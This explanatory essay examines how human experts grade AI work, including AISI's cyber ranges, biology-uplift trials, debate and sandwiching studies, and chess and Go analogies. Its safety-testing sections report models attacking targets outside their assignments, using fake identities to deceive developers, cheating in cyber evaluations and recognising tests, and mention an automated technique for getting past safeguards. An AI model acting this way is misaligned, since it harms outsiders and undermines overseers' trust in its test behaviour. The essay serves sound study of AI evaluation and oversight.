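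Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, has since replaced the professional graders with an AI model in its own version of the test, GDPval-AA. Claude Fable 5 ranked first on it in June, with a rating of 1932. *WorkFactory* (2026) includes the judge's instructions, which are to inspect both submissions, cite evidence for its choice and ignore any clues about who produced them. Professionals still supplied the tasks, but a rating based on a model's choices does not show how often a professional would prefer Fable 5's work.

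*Joules-to-GDP* (2026) also used a model as its judge, and checked it against two other small models. Any two of the three agreed on 72 to 77 percent of comparisons, about as often as professionals agree with each other. But the three models could be making the same mistakes.

### Whole projects in the Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) relies on human judges to grade larger pieces of work. It contains 240 projects, such as animations, architectural plans and computer games, most of them from freelancers who had already done the work for clients. The average project took 28.9 hours and cost $633. Evaluators compare the AI's files with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work.

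The Remote Labor Index asks evaluators for an overall verdict and a written justification. The team tried detailed rubrics first but dropped them because a design could meet every criterion and still look unprofessional. Browne and Euwe had the same difficulty explaining their verdict on Friedel's chess position.

In October 2025 the best agent completed 2.5 percent of the projects to this standard. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

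This progress makes the evaluators' work harder. Mazeika and colleagues reported that evaluators agreed more than 94 percent of the time, but nearly all the AI work they saw was plainly inadequate. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 2.5 percent of projects would agree about 95 percent of the time. If each accepted a random 41.3 percent, they would agree only 52 percent of the time, so high agreement would now be much better evidence that the verdicts are reliable. In GDPval, too, professionals agreed most about the weakest models' work.

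### The market for expert contractors

AI companies often hire these experts through intermediaries. One intermediary, Mercor, says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week, according to 凤凰网. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce that includes laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, people with full-time jobs who want extra income, and recent graduates with advanced degrees.

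Pay depends heavily on the speciality. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) found recruiters offering civil rights lawyers $400 an hour, and *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (Malone, 2026) reports rates of $100 or more for specialists. The copywriting job that first drew one contractor, Katya, to Mercor was advertised at $45 and up.

Katya (a pseudonym) had lost work in content marketing to AI. She joined several hundred people writing questions, ideal answers and detailed criteria for an unnamed client. Two days later the project stopped, and the client then cancelled it. Her next project was rating chatbot conversations for tone and for how well the chatbot followed instructions. Many of the conversations were apparently with people in Malaysia and Vietnam who were practising English.

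These reports fit the view that demand has moved towards specialists, but they do not prove it. They give pay rates and individual stories, not the number of people in each kind of job. Katya's second project also shows that companies still pay for judgements that need no professional qualification.

Specialists' jobs may not be secure either. A company can keep using a rubric after its author has left, just as the developers of Neurogammon could keep using recorded expert games. But rubrics become obsolete faster than game records, because models improve until the old questions no longer distinguish one model from another. OpenAI replaced HealthBench after about a year and a half, and had to go back to physicians to create the replacement.

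## Security specialists and biologists who test frontier models

Safety testers look for ways an AI model could do serious harm, such as by breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. Some work for the companies that build the models, and others work for outside bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government organisation founded in 2023. In its first two years, AISI studied more than 30 frontier systems.

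Testers first decide which dangers are worth testing. They then build tasks that stand in for those dangers and measure how well human experts do on them. They also probe the models by hand (red-teaming) and decide what the results mean. Expert testers and judges in the game projects worked with rules that already existed, but safety testers also have to devise the tests.

Testers can score a cybersecurity attempt by its outcome, without a rubric, because the model either gains control of the target computer or does not. In biology, testers cannot let anyone attempt the dangerous task itself, so they have to use safe substitutes, and it is less clear what success at a substitute shows.

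### A small network and a hardened one

A cyber range is a simulated network that experts build for a model to attack. A range called The Last Ones represents a small, weakly defended company. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* divides the attack into 32 steps and estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete them. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. Counting steps was useful because it measured the progress of earlier models, none of which had finished the attack.

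Mythos Preview failed on another range, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial equipment. AISI warned that this did not necessarily mean the model was weak with such equipment, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. Someone had to examine the failed attempts to know that. A newer version later completed both ranges and, The Decoder reported, finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, two equally good versions would differ by at least as much as these two did about a quarter of the time, so the success on Cooling Tower is better evidence of improvement.

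AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its design. The range represents a company doing sensitive commercial research. It follows many standard defensive practices and, unlike The Last Ones, has no deliberately planted way in. According to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, the range took five months to design, build and secure, and AISI had expected it to stay difficult for much longer than it did. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reported that two of the three OpenAI models AISI tested solved the range in every completed run.

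| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The five hours in Constantin's headline were GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took about a third of the median time.

A model that succeeded 78 percent of the time would complete 12 runs in a row only about 5 percent of the time, so GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this range is probably above 78 percent. It is much harder to know how well the range represents a real company.

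### What the score could not show

A setup error gave the models more access to the internal systems than AISI had intended. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that they still had no login details but were in roughly the position of an attacker who already had a foothold. The runs are therefore good evidence of what the models can do once inside a network, but weak evidence that they could have got in from outside. The score of 12 out of 12 doesn't reflect this difference, so an evaluator had to know what access the models were supposed to have and decide what the result still showed despite the error. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

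AISI also switched off the safeguards that OpenAI uses to block harmful requests, because it wanted to measure what the models could do without them. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists other conditions that AISI disclosed. The table adds the likely effect of each on the models' task, compared with attacking a real company.

| Condition | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Nobody watching for attacks or responding to them | Easier |
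| Extra access from the setup error | Easier |
| One built-in Windows protection turned off for technical reasons | Easier |
| Security updates only from before September 2026 | Easier |
| Small network without cloud services or real users | Unclear, with fewer ways in but less to search |
| No internet access | Harder |
| No help from a person | Harder |

AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", since the models might do better with more money, better tools or a person steering them. That is reasonable as a description of the models' abilities, but they could do worse against a real company, whose security team might notice the attack and stop it.

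Someone also has to compare the result with developers' own standards. OpenAI rates a model's cyber abilities as "Critical", its highest level, if the model can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on "hardened targets" when given only a general goal. A model also qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems. No program can decide whether a network counts as hardened when it has one protection turned off and no defenders. AISI judged that its results supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models.

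### Biology questions and a real laboratory

Virology experts wrote and reviewed the 279 questions in the Virology Capabilities Test, which cover practical laboratory problems and exclude explicitly hazardous material. Developers still use the test's human baseline to judge new models. For example, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses the 107 questions that need no images and reports expert accuracy of 21.1 percent on them.

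Strict marking helps explain why this score seems low for specialists. Each question lists several statements, and an answer counts only if it selects all the true ones and no false ones. If experts judged each of five statements correctly 73 percent of the time, and their mistakes were independent, they would get about 21 percent of the questions right (0.73⁵). Someone guessing at random would get about 3 percent.

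In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) cite earlier work in which a leading model outscored 94 percent of expert virologists on a virology test, even in their own specialities. They tested whether such models also help people with little experience of biology. Novices worked on eight sets of tasks, either with AI models or with only the internet. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, and they outscored experts on three of the four tests with an expert baseline.

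The comparison with the experts was not fair, however. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use AI or ask colleagues, while the novices had ample time. Only ten novices took the written tests, though each answered questions both with and without AI. The models alone often did better than the novices who used them, just as GPT-4 alone had done better than the physicians who used it.

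Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with either AI and the internet or the internet alone. In 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, the participants attempted five tasks that together resembled work relevant to biological weapons. They received training only in safety and how to use AI. The main measure was how many completed the three core tasks.

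| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, but the group with AI was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. In a combined analysis that they had not planned in advance, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times.

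These studies can have different results because they measured different things. A model can describe a procedure correctly to someone who lacks the manual skill to carry it out. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, presumably because they could watch people work. Novices may also be unable to tell when a model is wrong. The group with AI asked for materials sooner, but was no more likely to ask for the right ones.

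Requiring people to complete several tasks also makes modest help hard to detect. Suppose AI raised a novice's chance of success at each of three independent tasks from 40 to 45 percent. The chance of completing all three would rise from 6.4 to 9.1 percent, so in a group of 77, about seven people would succeed instead of five. The trial was far too small to distinguish such a difference from luck.

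The written tests therefore probably overstate what AI would let a novice do, while the completion rates may understate how much AI helps. Both studies used models from 2025, and the models of late 2026 may help more. To find out, biologists would have to run another laboratory trial, which takes months, though they could repeat a written test in an afternoon.

### Automated scores and outside testers

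Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, a public test of the ability to exploit software flaws. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored only 39.0 percent on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The model may have learned about the older flaws in training, or the new ones may be harder to exploit. Either way, the perfect score showed only that the old test had become too easy for the model.

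In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the outside security firm Irregular reports its test results. In one test, models look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware.

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the labels did not match how difficult the challenges were for the models. AISI has noticed a similar problem when it ranks tasks by how long human experts need for them, because models do poorly on some tasks that people finish quickly. The experts' sense of difficulty is still useful for describing a test, but it does not reliably predict which tasks a model will fail.

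Outside testers also examined the model's behaviour. According to Gooding, OpenAI praised GPT-6 Astra in its announcement for staying within the boundaries of its tasks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that in tests before its release, the model attacked targets outside its assignment more often than two earlier OpenAI models did, and sometimes used fake identities to deceive software developers. AISI had switched off the filters meant to block such behaviour, so the tests do not show how often it would happen in ordinary use.

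AISI used Petri, a tool in which AI models simulate the whole scenario, so this does not show that manual testing is better than automation. But people had decided what to test for. In July 2026, models in AISI's own cyber tests had acted against real people who had nothing to do with the evaluation. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack a real software project, though AISI (2026) found that this caused no real-world harm. After this and similar incidents elsewhere, AISI knew what to look for in the next model.

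Models increasingly recognize tests, which makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence that they will behave well elsewhere. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, in which Anthropic reports its safety tests. In 43 percent of the automated audits, an examination of the model's internal activity linked its awareness of a test to a choice it made, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema objects that the card does little to estimate whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

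Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model appears to believe that nothing is real. They base this on simulations of the July incident, in which Mythos 5 often reasoned, without valid justification, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people.

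### The work that is growing

Software already runs the attempts and records whether they succeed, and it is taking over some of the probing too. In February 2026 AISI introduced an automated technique for getting past the safeguards of the best-defended models. As with the attack on KataGo, a program can keep trying strange approaches long after a person would have given up. Another AISI tool determines when a test has run long enough, much as Fishtest does for chess engines. AISI has also used frontier models to search its own research platform for configuration mistakes, so people may eventually need less time to catch errors like the one in Zero Energy.

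Reviewing what a model did now takes more work. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so evaluators cannot assume that a model that reached the goal used the ability being tested. The record of a single attempt can also be very long. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73 million tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. At three quarters of a word per token, that would be about 55 million words, though much of it may be the same text processed again. AISI has built software to help evaluators find relevant passages, but they still check their interpretation against the record.

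Testers also have to protect outsiders from the tests, whereas Joel Benjamin never had to worry that Deep Blue would do something outside the game. Since the July incident, AISI has strengthened the isolation and monitoring of its evaluations.

Automation has reduced experts' work least in designing new tests. Fishtest cannot run out of difficult opponents, because each new version of Stockfish plays the one before it. A cyber range, however, stays only as hard as its builders made it. The first time AISI used Zero Energy, it could distinguish between OpenAI's two strongest models only by time and cost.

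## Whether experts can judge a system stronger than themselves

AISI's staff did not have to be better hackers than GPT-6.2 Astra to see that it had taken over their network. An expert who reads a model's medical advice or research plan usually has no such clear sign of success and has to judge the content. The history of games gives some reason to expect that experts' judgment will stop working once models know more than they do, but the argument also needs a step that cannot be drawn from games.

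### From building programs to judging them

The "bitter lesson" that Gowers mentioned comes from Richard Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), which draws on speech recognition and computer vision as well as chess and Go. Sutton observes that researchers keep building their own knowledge into AI programs, which helps at first but later holds the programs back. Breakthroughs eventually come from search and learning, which keep improving as computers get faster.

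Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, extend this argument from experts' knowledge to their ratings. They call an expert's rating of an answer "prejudgement", because the expert gives it without seeing what the answer leads to. A system trained on such ratings cannot discover strategies that the experts fail to appreciate. In backgammon, for example, nearly every expert in 1990 would have rewarded a program for slotting and marked it down for splitting, which later turned out to be better.

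Both texts are about how to build strong systems. To reach a conclusion about evaluators, the argument has to go roughly like this:

1. In games, programs improved most in the long run when search and learning replaced knowledge that experts had supplied.
2. The same will happen in other fields, so AI systems will become better than experts at the work itself.
3. People cannot reliably judge work by a system that is better at it than they are.
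4. Something else, such as measured results or another AI system, can judge the work instead.
5. Developers will therefore stop needing experts as evaluators.

A football coach who can no longer outrun the players, for example, might accept the first two premises but reject the third. The fourth premise matters just as much, because if neither people nor anything else can judge the work, developers will still need experts, but the experts will do the job badly.

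Even the first premise is less secure than Sutton makes it sound. He attributes Kasparov's defeat in 1997 to massive, deep search, but Deep Blue's team spent most of its time before the match on chess knowledge. AlphaStar hardly learned at all without human games, and Stockfish still benefits from inputs that people designed. Sutton could reply that human knowledge always helps in the short term and that these programs will eventually drop it, as Stockfish dropped its hand-written evaluation. He may be right, but he doesn't say how long the long run is, so a program that still uses human knowledge can never quite count as evidence against his claim.

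### How other work differs from a game

The rules of a game settle who has won. Silver and Sutton think the wider world also has many usable signals, such as costs, exam results and resting heart rates. These are easy to collect, but it is harder to tell whether a particular piece of advice changed them. The trial in Kenya included thousands of patients, but its results still did not show whether AI assistance had made treatment more or less likely to fail.

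Games also have a perfect simulator, which let AlphaZero play millions of games in a few hours. Mathematics has something similar in the proof checker. DeepMind's AlphaProof started from about 100,000 human-written formal proofs and generated a hundred million more by working with one. Medicine has no equivalent, and Silver and Sutton acknowledge that a new drug will still need long trials. They also write that the systems that mastered games did not extend to open-ended problems.

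A game has a fixed goal, but someone who wants to get fitter may care about sleep, strength or feeling better. Silver and Sutton suggest that a network could combine signals such as heart rate and step count to suit the user's goal, and adjust the combination when the user is dissatisfied. This keeps the user in charge of the goal. But users can report only what they notice, and a training plan that slowly damages a knee may feel fine for months.

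Finally, a game program faces an opponent who tries to punish its mistakes, while an AI assistant serves a user who may never look for them. Impressing the opponent does not make a Go move better, but a model that learns from people's ratings is rewarded whenever an answer looks good to the rater, even if the answer is bad.

Slow results and the lack of a simulator make it harder to replace experts with measurements, so they count against premise 4. Unclear aims are another reason for people to stay involved. But the last difference supports premise 3, because a system that learns from its judges' approval may learn to mislead them.

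### When checking is easier than producing

One reason to doubt premise 3 is that people can often check an answer they could not have found. Suppose White can force checkmate in two moves, and every position has 30 legal moves. Someone who has to find the mate may need to try 30 first moves, 30 replies to each, and 30 second moves after each reply, or 27,000 lines. If they are given the first move and a mating answer to every reply, they have only 30 lines to check, which a beginner who knows the rules could do. Mathematicians rely on the same advantage when they use the program Lean to check a proof.

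The advantage disappears when the only way to check an answer is to work it out again. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) asked experts to oversee an AI system that graded students' tests. Most of them began by grading every test by hand and comparing their grades with the AI's, then realized they could not get through them all. They proposed checking only the tests where they expected the AI to do worse, such as those with unusual answers or with zero or full points. That saves time, but it works only if the mistakes are where the overseers expect them. No one using KataGo for ordinary games, for example, would have thought to check how it handled rings.

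Judging a quiet chess move is more like grading than like checking a forced mate, because calling a move best means comparing it with all the others, and the reasons it is better may not appear on the board until dozens of moves later.

### Grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's ideas

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tested whether top players could learn to find moves of this kind. They extracted ideas from AlphaZero and taught them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

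AlphaZero's network turns every position into a long list of numbers. The researchers took a line of play that AlphaZero preferred and a worse one from the same search, and looked for a set of weights, v, such that

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step. Here z⁺ and z⁻ are the network's numbers for the better and the worse line, and the dot means multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results. If the network used only three numbers, for example, and they were (0.9, 0.2, 0.5) in the better line and (0.3, 0.4, 0.5) in the worse one, the weights (1, 0, 0) would satisfy the condition, because 0.9 is more than 0.3. The method favours small weights, most of them zero, so that v captures one idea and not a mixture. Nobody has to know in advance what the idea is.

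To find ideas that could be taught, the researchers kept a candidate only if an earlier version of AlphaZero had not yet learned it but could do so from examples. They discarded 97.6 percent of the candidates this way, then dropped about a quarter of the rest because human games expressed them just as well as AlphaZero's games did.

The grandmasters first solved a set of puzzles based on these ideas. They then saw AlphaZero's solutions, without any explanation in words, and solved new puzzles based on the same ideas.

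| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the players improved from 25 to 47 percent after seeing AlphaZero's solutions. This is encouraging, but the study had no comparison group that practised without seeing them. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the players may partly have learned to expect strange moves.

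In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to e3, a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to g5, provoking a black pawn to advance to h6, and only then retreated it to e3. The detour seemed pointless until several moves later, when AlphaZero gave up its queen for a bishop and a knight. The pawn on h6 left Black's king exposed, so White stood better after a sacrifice that would otherwise have lost.

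The players' comments suggest that they could appreciate such ideas more easily than find them. One called a solution a "very nice idea which is hard to spot". However, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), a preprint of the study, describes grandmasters who mentioned AlphaZero's move but did not choose it.

The scoring is the study's main limitation as evidence about evaluation. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's, so a grandmaster who found a mistake in AlphaZero's line would have lost a point. The study shows that very strong players can learn to predict a stronger system, but it does not test whether they can tell when that system is wrong.

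Experts may also find it hard to follow a system's reasons because those reasons don't correspond to human ideas. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85 percent accuracy in its early layers, but only 50 to 65 percent in its deeper layers.

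### Go professionals who play more like engines

Go professionals have now studied with superhuman programs for years. In October 2026, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues published *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, an analysis of professional games since 1980. They estimated "tension", meaning how strongly the unsettled parts of the board depend on one another, by repeatedly adding a stone at random and recording which groups and areas KataGo re-evaluated together.

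Tension in professionals' games was fairly stable until 2007, then rose, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and has since stayed above its pre-2007 level. This higher tension makes their play more like that of engines. Ordinary improvement probably doesn't fully explain the change, because among amateurs tension falls as players get stronger. But the rise began about eight years before AlphaGo, when Go programs were still much weaker than professionals, so learning from superhuman programs cannot explain the whole rise.

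Cerioli and colleagues did not test whether professionals can tell an engine's good moves from its bad ones. Playing like an engine could even make its bad moves harder to recognize. They cite earlier research linking exposure to AI with better moves, but also with players using fewer patterns. Someone who learns judgment from KataGo may also learn its mistakes, which could be another reason professionals who trained with it did not discover how to exploit its weakness with rings.

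### Advice from players who may be lying

"Deception chess" tests what happens when some advisers try to mislead the player, which AlphaZero and KataGo did not do. A weak player faces an opponent who would normally win, and gets advice from three people who are stronger than both of them. One adviser wants the player to win and the other two want the player to lose, but the player does not know which is which.

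*Deception Chess* (Zane, 2023) reports on the first game, in which Zane was the honest adviser. The weak player, Alex, had a rating of very roughly 850, and the opponent was a chess program with an estimated rating of about 1250. Alex won, although by the Elo formula Alex would have scored about 9 percent against the program without help.

The result looks less reassuring because Alex ended the game 70 percent confident that one of the two liars was the honest adviser. Both liars had recommended mostly good moves early on to gain trust. On move 21, Alex followed a liar's advice and played the best move on the board, while the honest adviser had suggested a worse one. Later the honest adviser proposed giving up a pawn to reach a simple, winning ending, and Alex refused because it looked like a trick.

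In the second game, the player, Max, was new to chess, and the advisers had ratings of around 1900. Max lost. The decisive mistake was a capture that Max made while running out of time, though the honest adviser had called it a horrible blunder. Because the gap in skill was so wide, the advisers could hardly discuss specific lines more than a move or two deep. They had to appeal to general principles, which a liar can do as easily as an honest player.

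The organizer ran only these two games, and Max had also misunderstood the chess notation and the number of liars, so there is too little evidence to conclude how the gap in skill affects the result. But the games show why a good outcome can be misleading. Someone who saw only the score of the first game would have thought that Alex could tell who was honest.

### Debate

Debate is a method of scalable oversight in which two AI systems of similar ability defend opposite answers and a weaker judge chooses between them. In the checkmate puzzle, if one debater wrongly claimed a forced mate, the other could find the reply that refutes it, and the judge would have to check only that line instead of all 30.

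Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tried this with 68 people as judges and 121 claims about COVID-19. Half the judges held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical. They first decided whether a claim was true, then either questioned two AI debaters or consulted a single AI adviser, and decided again. The adviser argued for a randomly assigned side, so it was wrong about half the time.

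For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues ran five experiments with 507 people in total, each of whom judged only one case. The claims were about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, and each debater had three turns of at most 100 words. In one version, several people judged the same debate and combined their answers in a weighted vote.

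| Study and method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues, single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate with weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Debate helped judges in both studies, but a single adviser did not help on average. Judges with a single adviser reached the right answer in about 84 percent of sessions when the adviser argued for the truth, but in only 37 percent when it argued for a falsehood, as calculated from the detailed figures of Rahman and colleagues. The judges followed the adviser too readily to be of much use as a check on it.

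Debate improves judges' accuracy only modestly. Guessing between two answers would be right half the time, so 57.6 percent accuracy is still poor. The judges in Rahman and colleagues' study accepted the wrong side in three debates out of ten. The benefit was also clearer for judges with mainstream views than for sceptical judges, whose improvement over the single-adviser condition could have been due to chance.

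It is also uncertain how much of the benefit comes from better judgment. In some earlier experiments, the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) points out that debate had less of an advantage when the judge could see the text too, which suggests that it had helped partly because the debaters quoted the relevant passages. In Rahman and colleagues' study, the debaters had reference sources to cite. A doctor or a referee may still benefit from having someone find the right passage, but that doesn't help when they already have the evidence and have trouble understanding it.

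Developers would like AI models to take over the judging, as premise 4 assumes. Rahman and colleagues found that models instructed to imitate particular kinds of people reached 78.5 percent, better than the real people. In a study by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9 to 90.4 percent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, but that drop could have been due to chance. Both models already knew far more about the topics than the human judges did, so debate could help them less.

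### AI critiques

A simpler form of assistance is to have an AI model write a critique and a person judge its value. At the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, AI reviews accompanied human reviews. According to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), survey respondents valued the AI reviews for catching technical errors that human reviewers had missed. They also complained that the AI misread papers and that its long lists of minor points made more work for everyone.

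A critique can also influence the person assessing it. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people read the same AI critique of a paper, then rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The paper's original reviewers, working independently, had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. This is only an illustration, since it involved one paper and four people. The closer agreement does not mean that the ratings were more accurate, because all four people started from the same list of faults and would probably all have missed any serious fault it omitted. One of the four did consult the original paper, and worried that the critique might be biased.

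### Sandwiching

To test whether debate or critiques improve people's judgments, researchers need to know the right answers, which they often get from experts. Non-experts supervise an AI system using one of these methods, and experts who took no part in the supervision mark the result. Researchers call this sandwiching because the system's ability lies between the non-experts' and the experts'. The non-experts stand in for future experts who will have to supervise systems stronger than themselves.

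The COVID-19 study has this structure, since experts had verified the claims against journal articles. If the experts' labels count as 100 percent accurate, the judges' first answers fell 36.8 percentage points short, and debate closed 6.9 of those points, or about 19 percent of the gap.

The method fails when the experts make too many mistakes. Suppose they write the answer key for 100 true-or-false questions and get 20 wrong. A supervisor who always agrees with the experts scores 100 but is right only 80 times. A better supervisor is right 90 times, and its mistakes are unrelated to the experts'. It matches the key on 72 of the 80 correct answers and 2 of the 20 wrong ones, so it scores only 74 and ranks below the worse supervisor. The method would have ranked Tesauro's backgammon networks in the wrong order for the same reason.

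When no expert is strong enough to mark the answers, researchers can use tasks whose outcomes become known later, such as forecasts, or plant errors in an AI system's work and count how many the supervisors find. However, people can plant only errors they can think of, and a stronger system may make kinds of mistakes that nobody would have thought of.

Games offer another solution, because an engine can check the expert's judgments. A grandmaster could receive advice from Stockfish, with bad moves mixed in, and decide which advice to trust. A longer search by the engine could then determine which advice was good, so researchers could score the grandmaster even though Stockfish is stronger than any human player. This would test premise 3 much better than the AlphaZero study, which rewarded agreement, or the two games of deception chess, in which the advisers were amateurs. It would still leave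 out some of the difficulty of other fields, because everyone in chess agrees on what the advice should achieve.

### Sceptics and defenders of expert oversight

Sceptics can point out that experts have often agreed with one another and been wrong. Silver and Sutton imagine an AI system trained to reproduce the expert answers of earlier times. A thousand years ago it would have explained physical events in religious terms, and 300 years ago in Newtonian terms. Experts of the time would have approved of its answers, however carefully they marked them. It took experiments to correct the mistakes. On this view, debate and critiques may help people apply what experts already know, but they cannot show that an idea is right if it contradicts that knowledge.

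Defenders of expert judgment can reply that people still have to interpret experiments, and that a judge can find a system's mistakes without being stronger than it in every respect. Kellin Pelrine was far weaker than KataGo, and so were the online players who found new kinds of ring that it misjudged.

*(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) defends oversight in social science, where there is seldom a clear outcome to learn from. Three economists or quantitative social scientists marked the results of 280 runs of an AI research system without knowing how each run had been set up. They agreed fairly well, with an average kappa of 0.67, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The study counted it as a success for oversight when the human researcher in charge noticed a design flaw and stopped a project. That makes sense if the purpose is to keep unreliable findings from being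 published, but a supervisor who stopped every project would never fail by this measure. The markers were also experts, so the study can only show how well oversight catches the kinds of mistakes that experts recognize.

Sceptics and defenders therefore have different kinds of mistakes in mind. The amateurs could recognize KataGo's blunder because it lost the ring of stones a few moves later. A flawed treatment plan might look sensible to every doctor who reads it and harm the patient years later. Silver and Sutton would use measured results to correct such a plan over time. Until those results arrive, the patient can rely only on the judgment of people and other AI systems.
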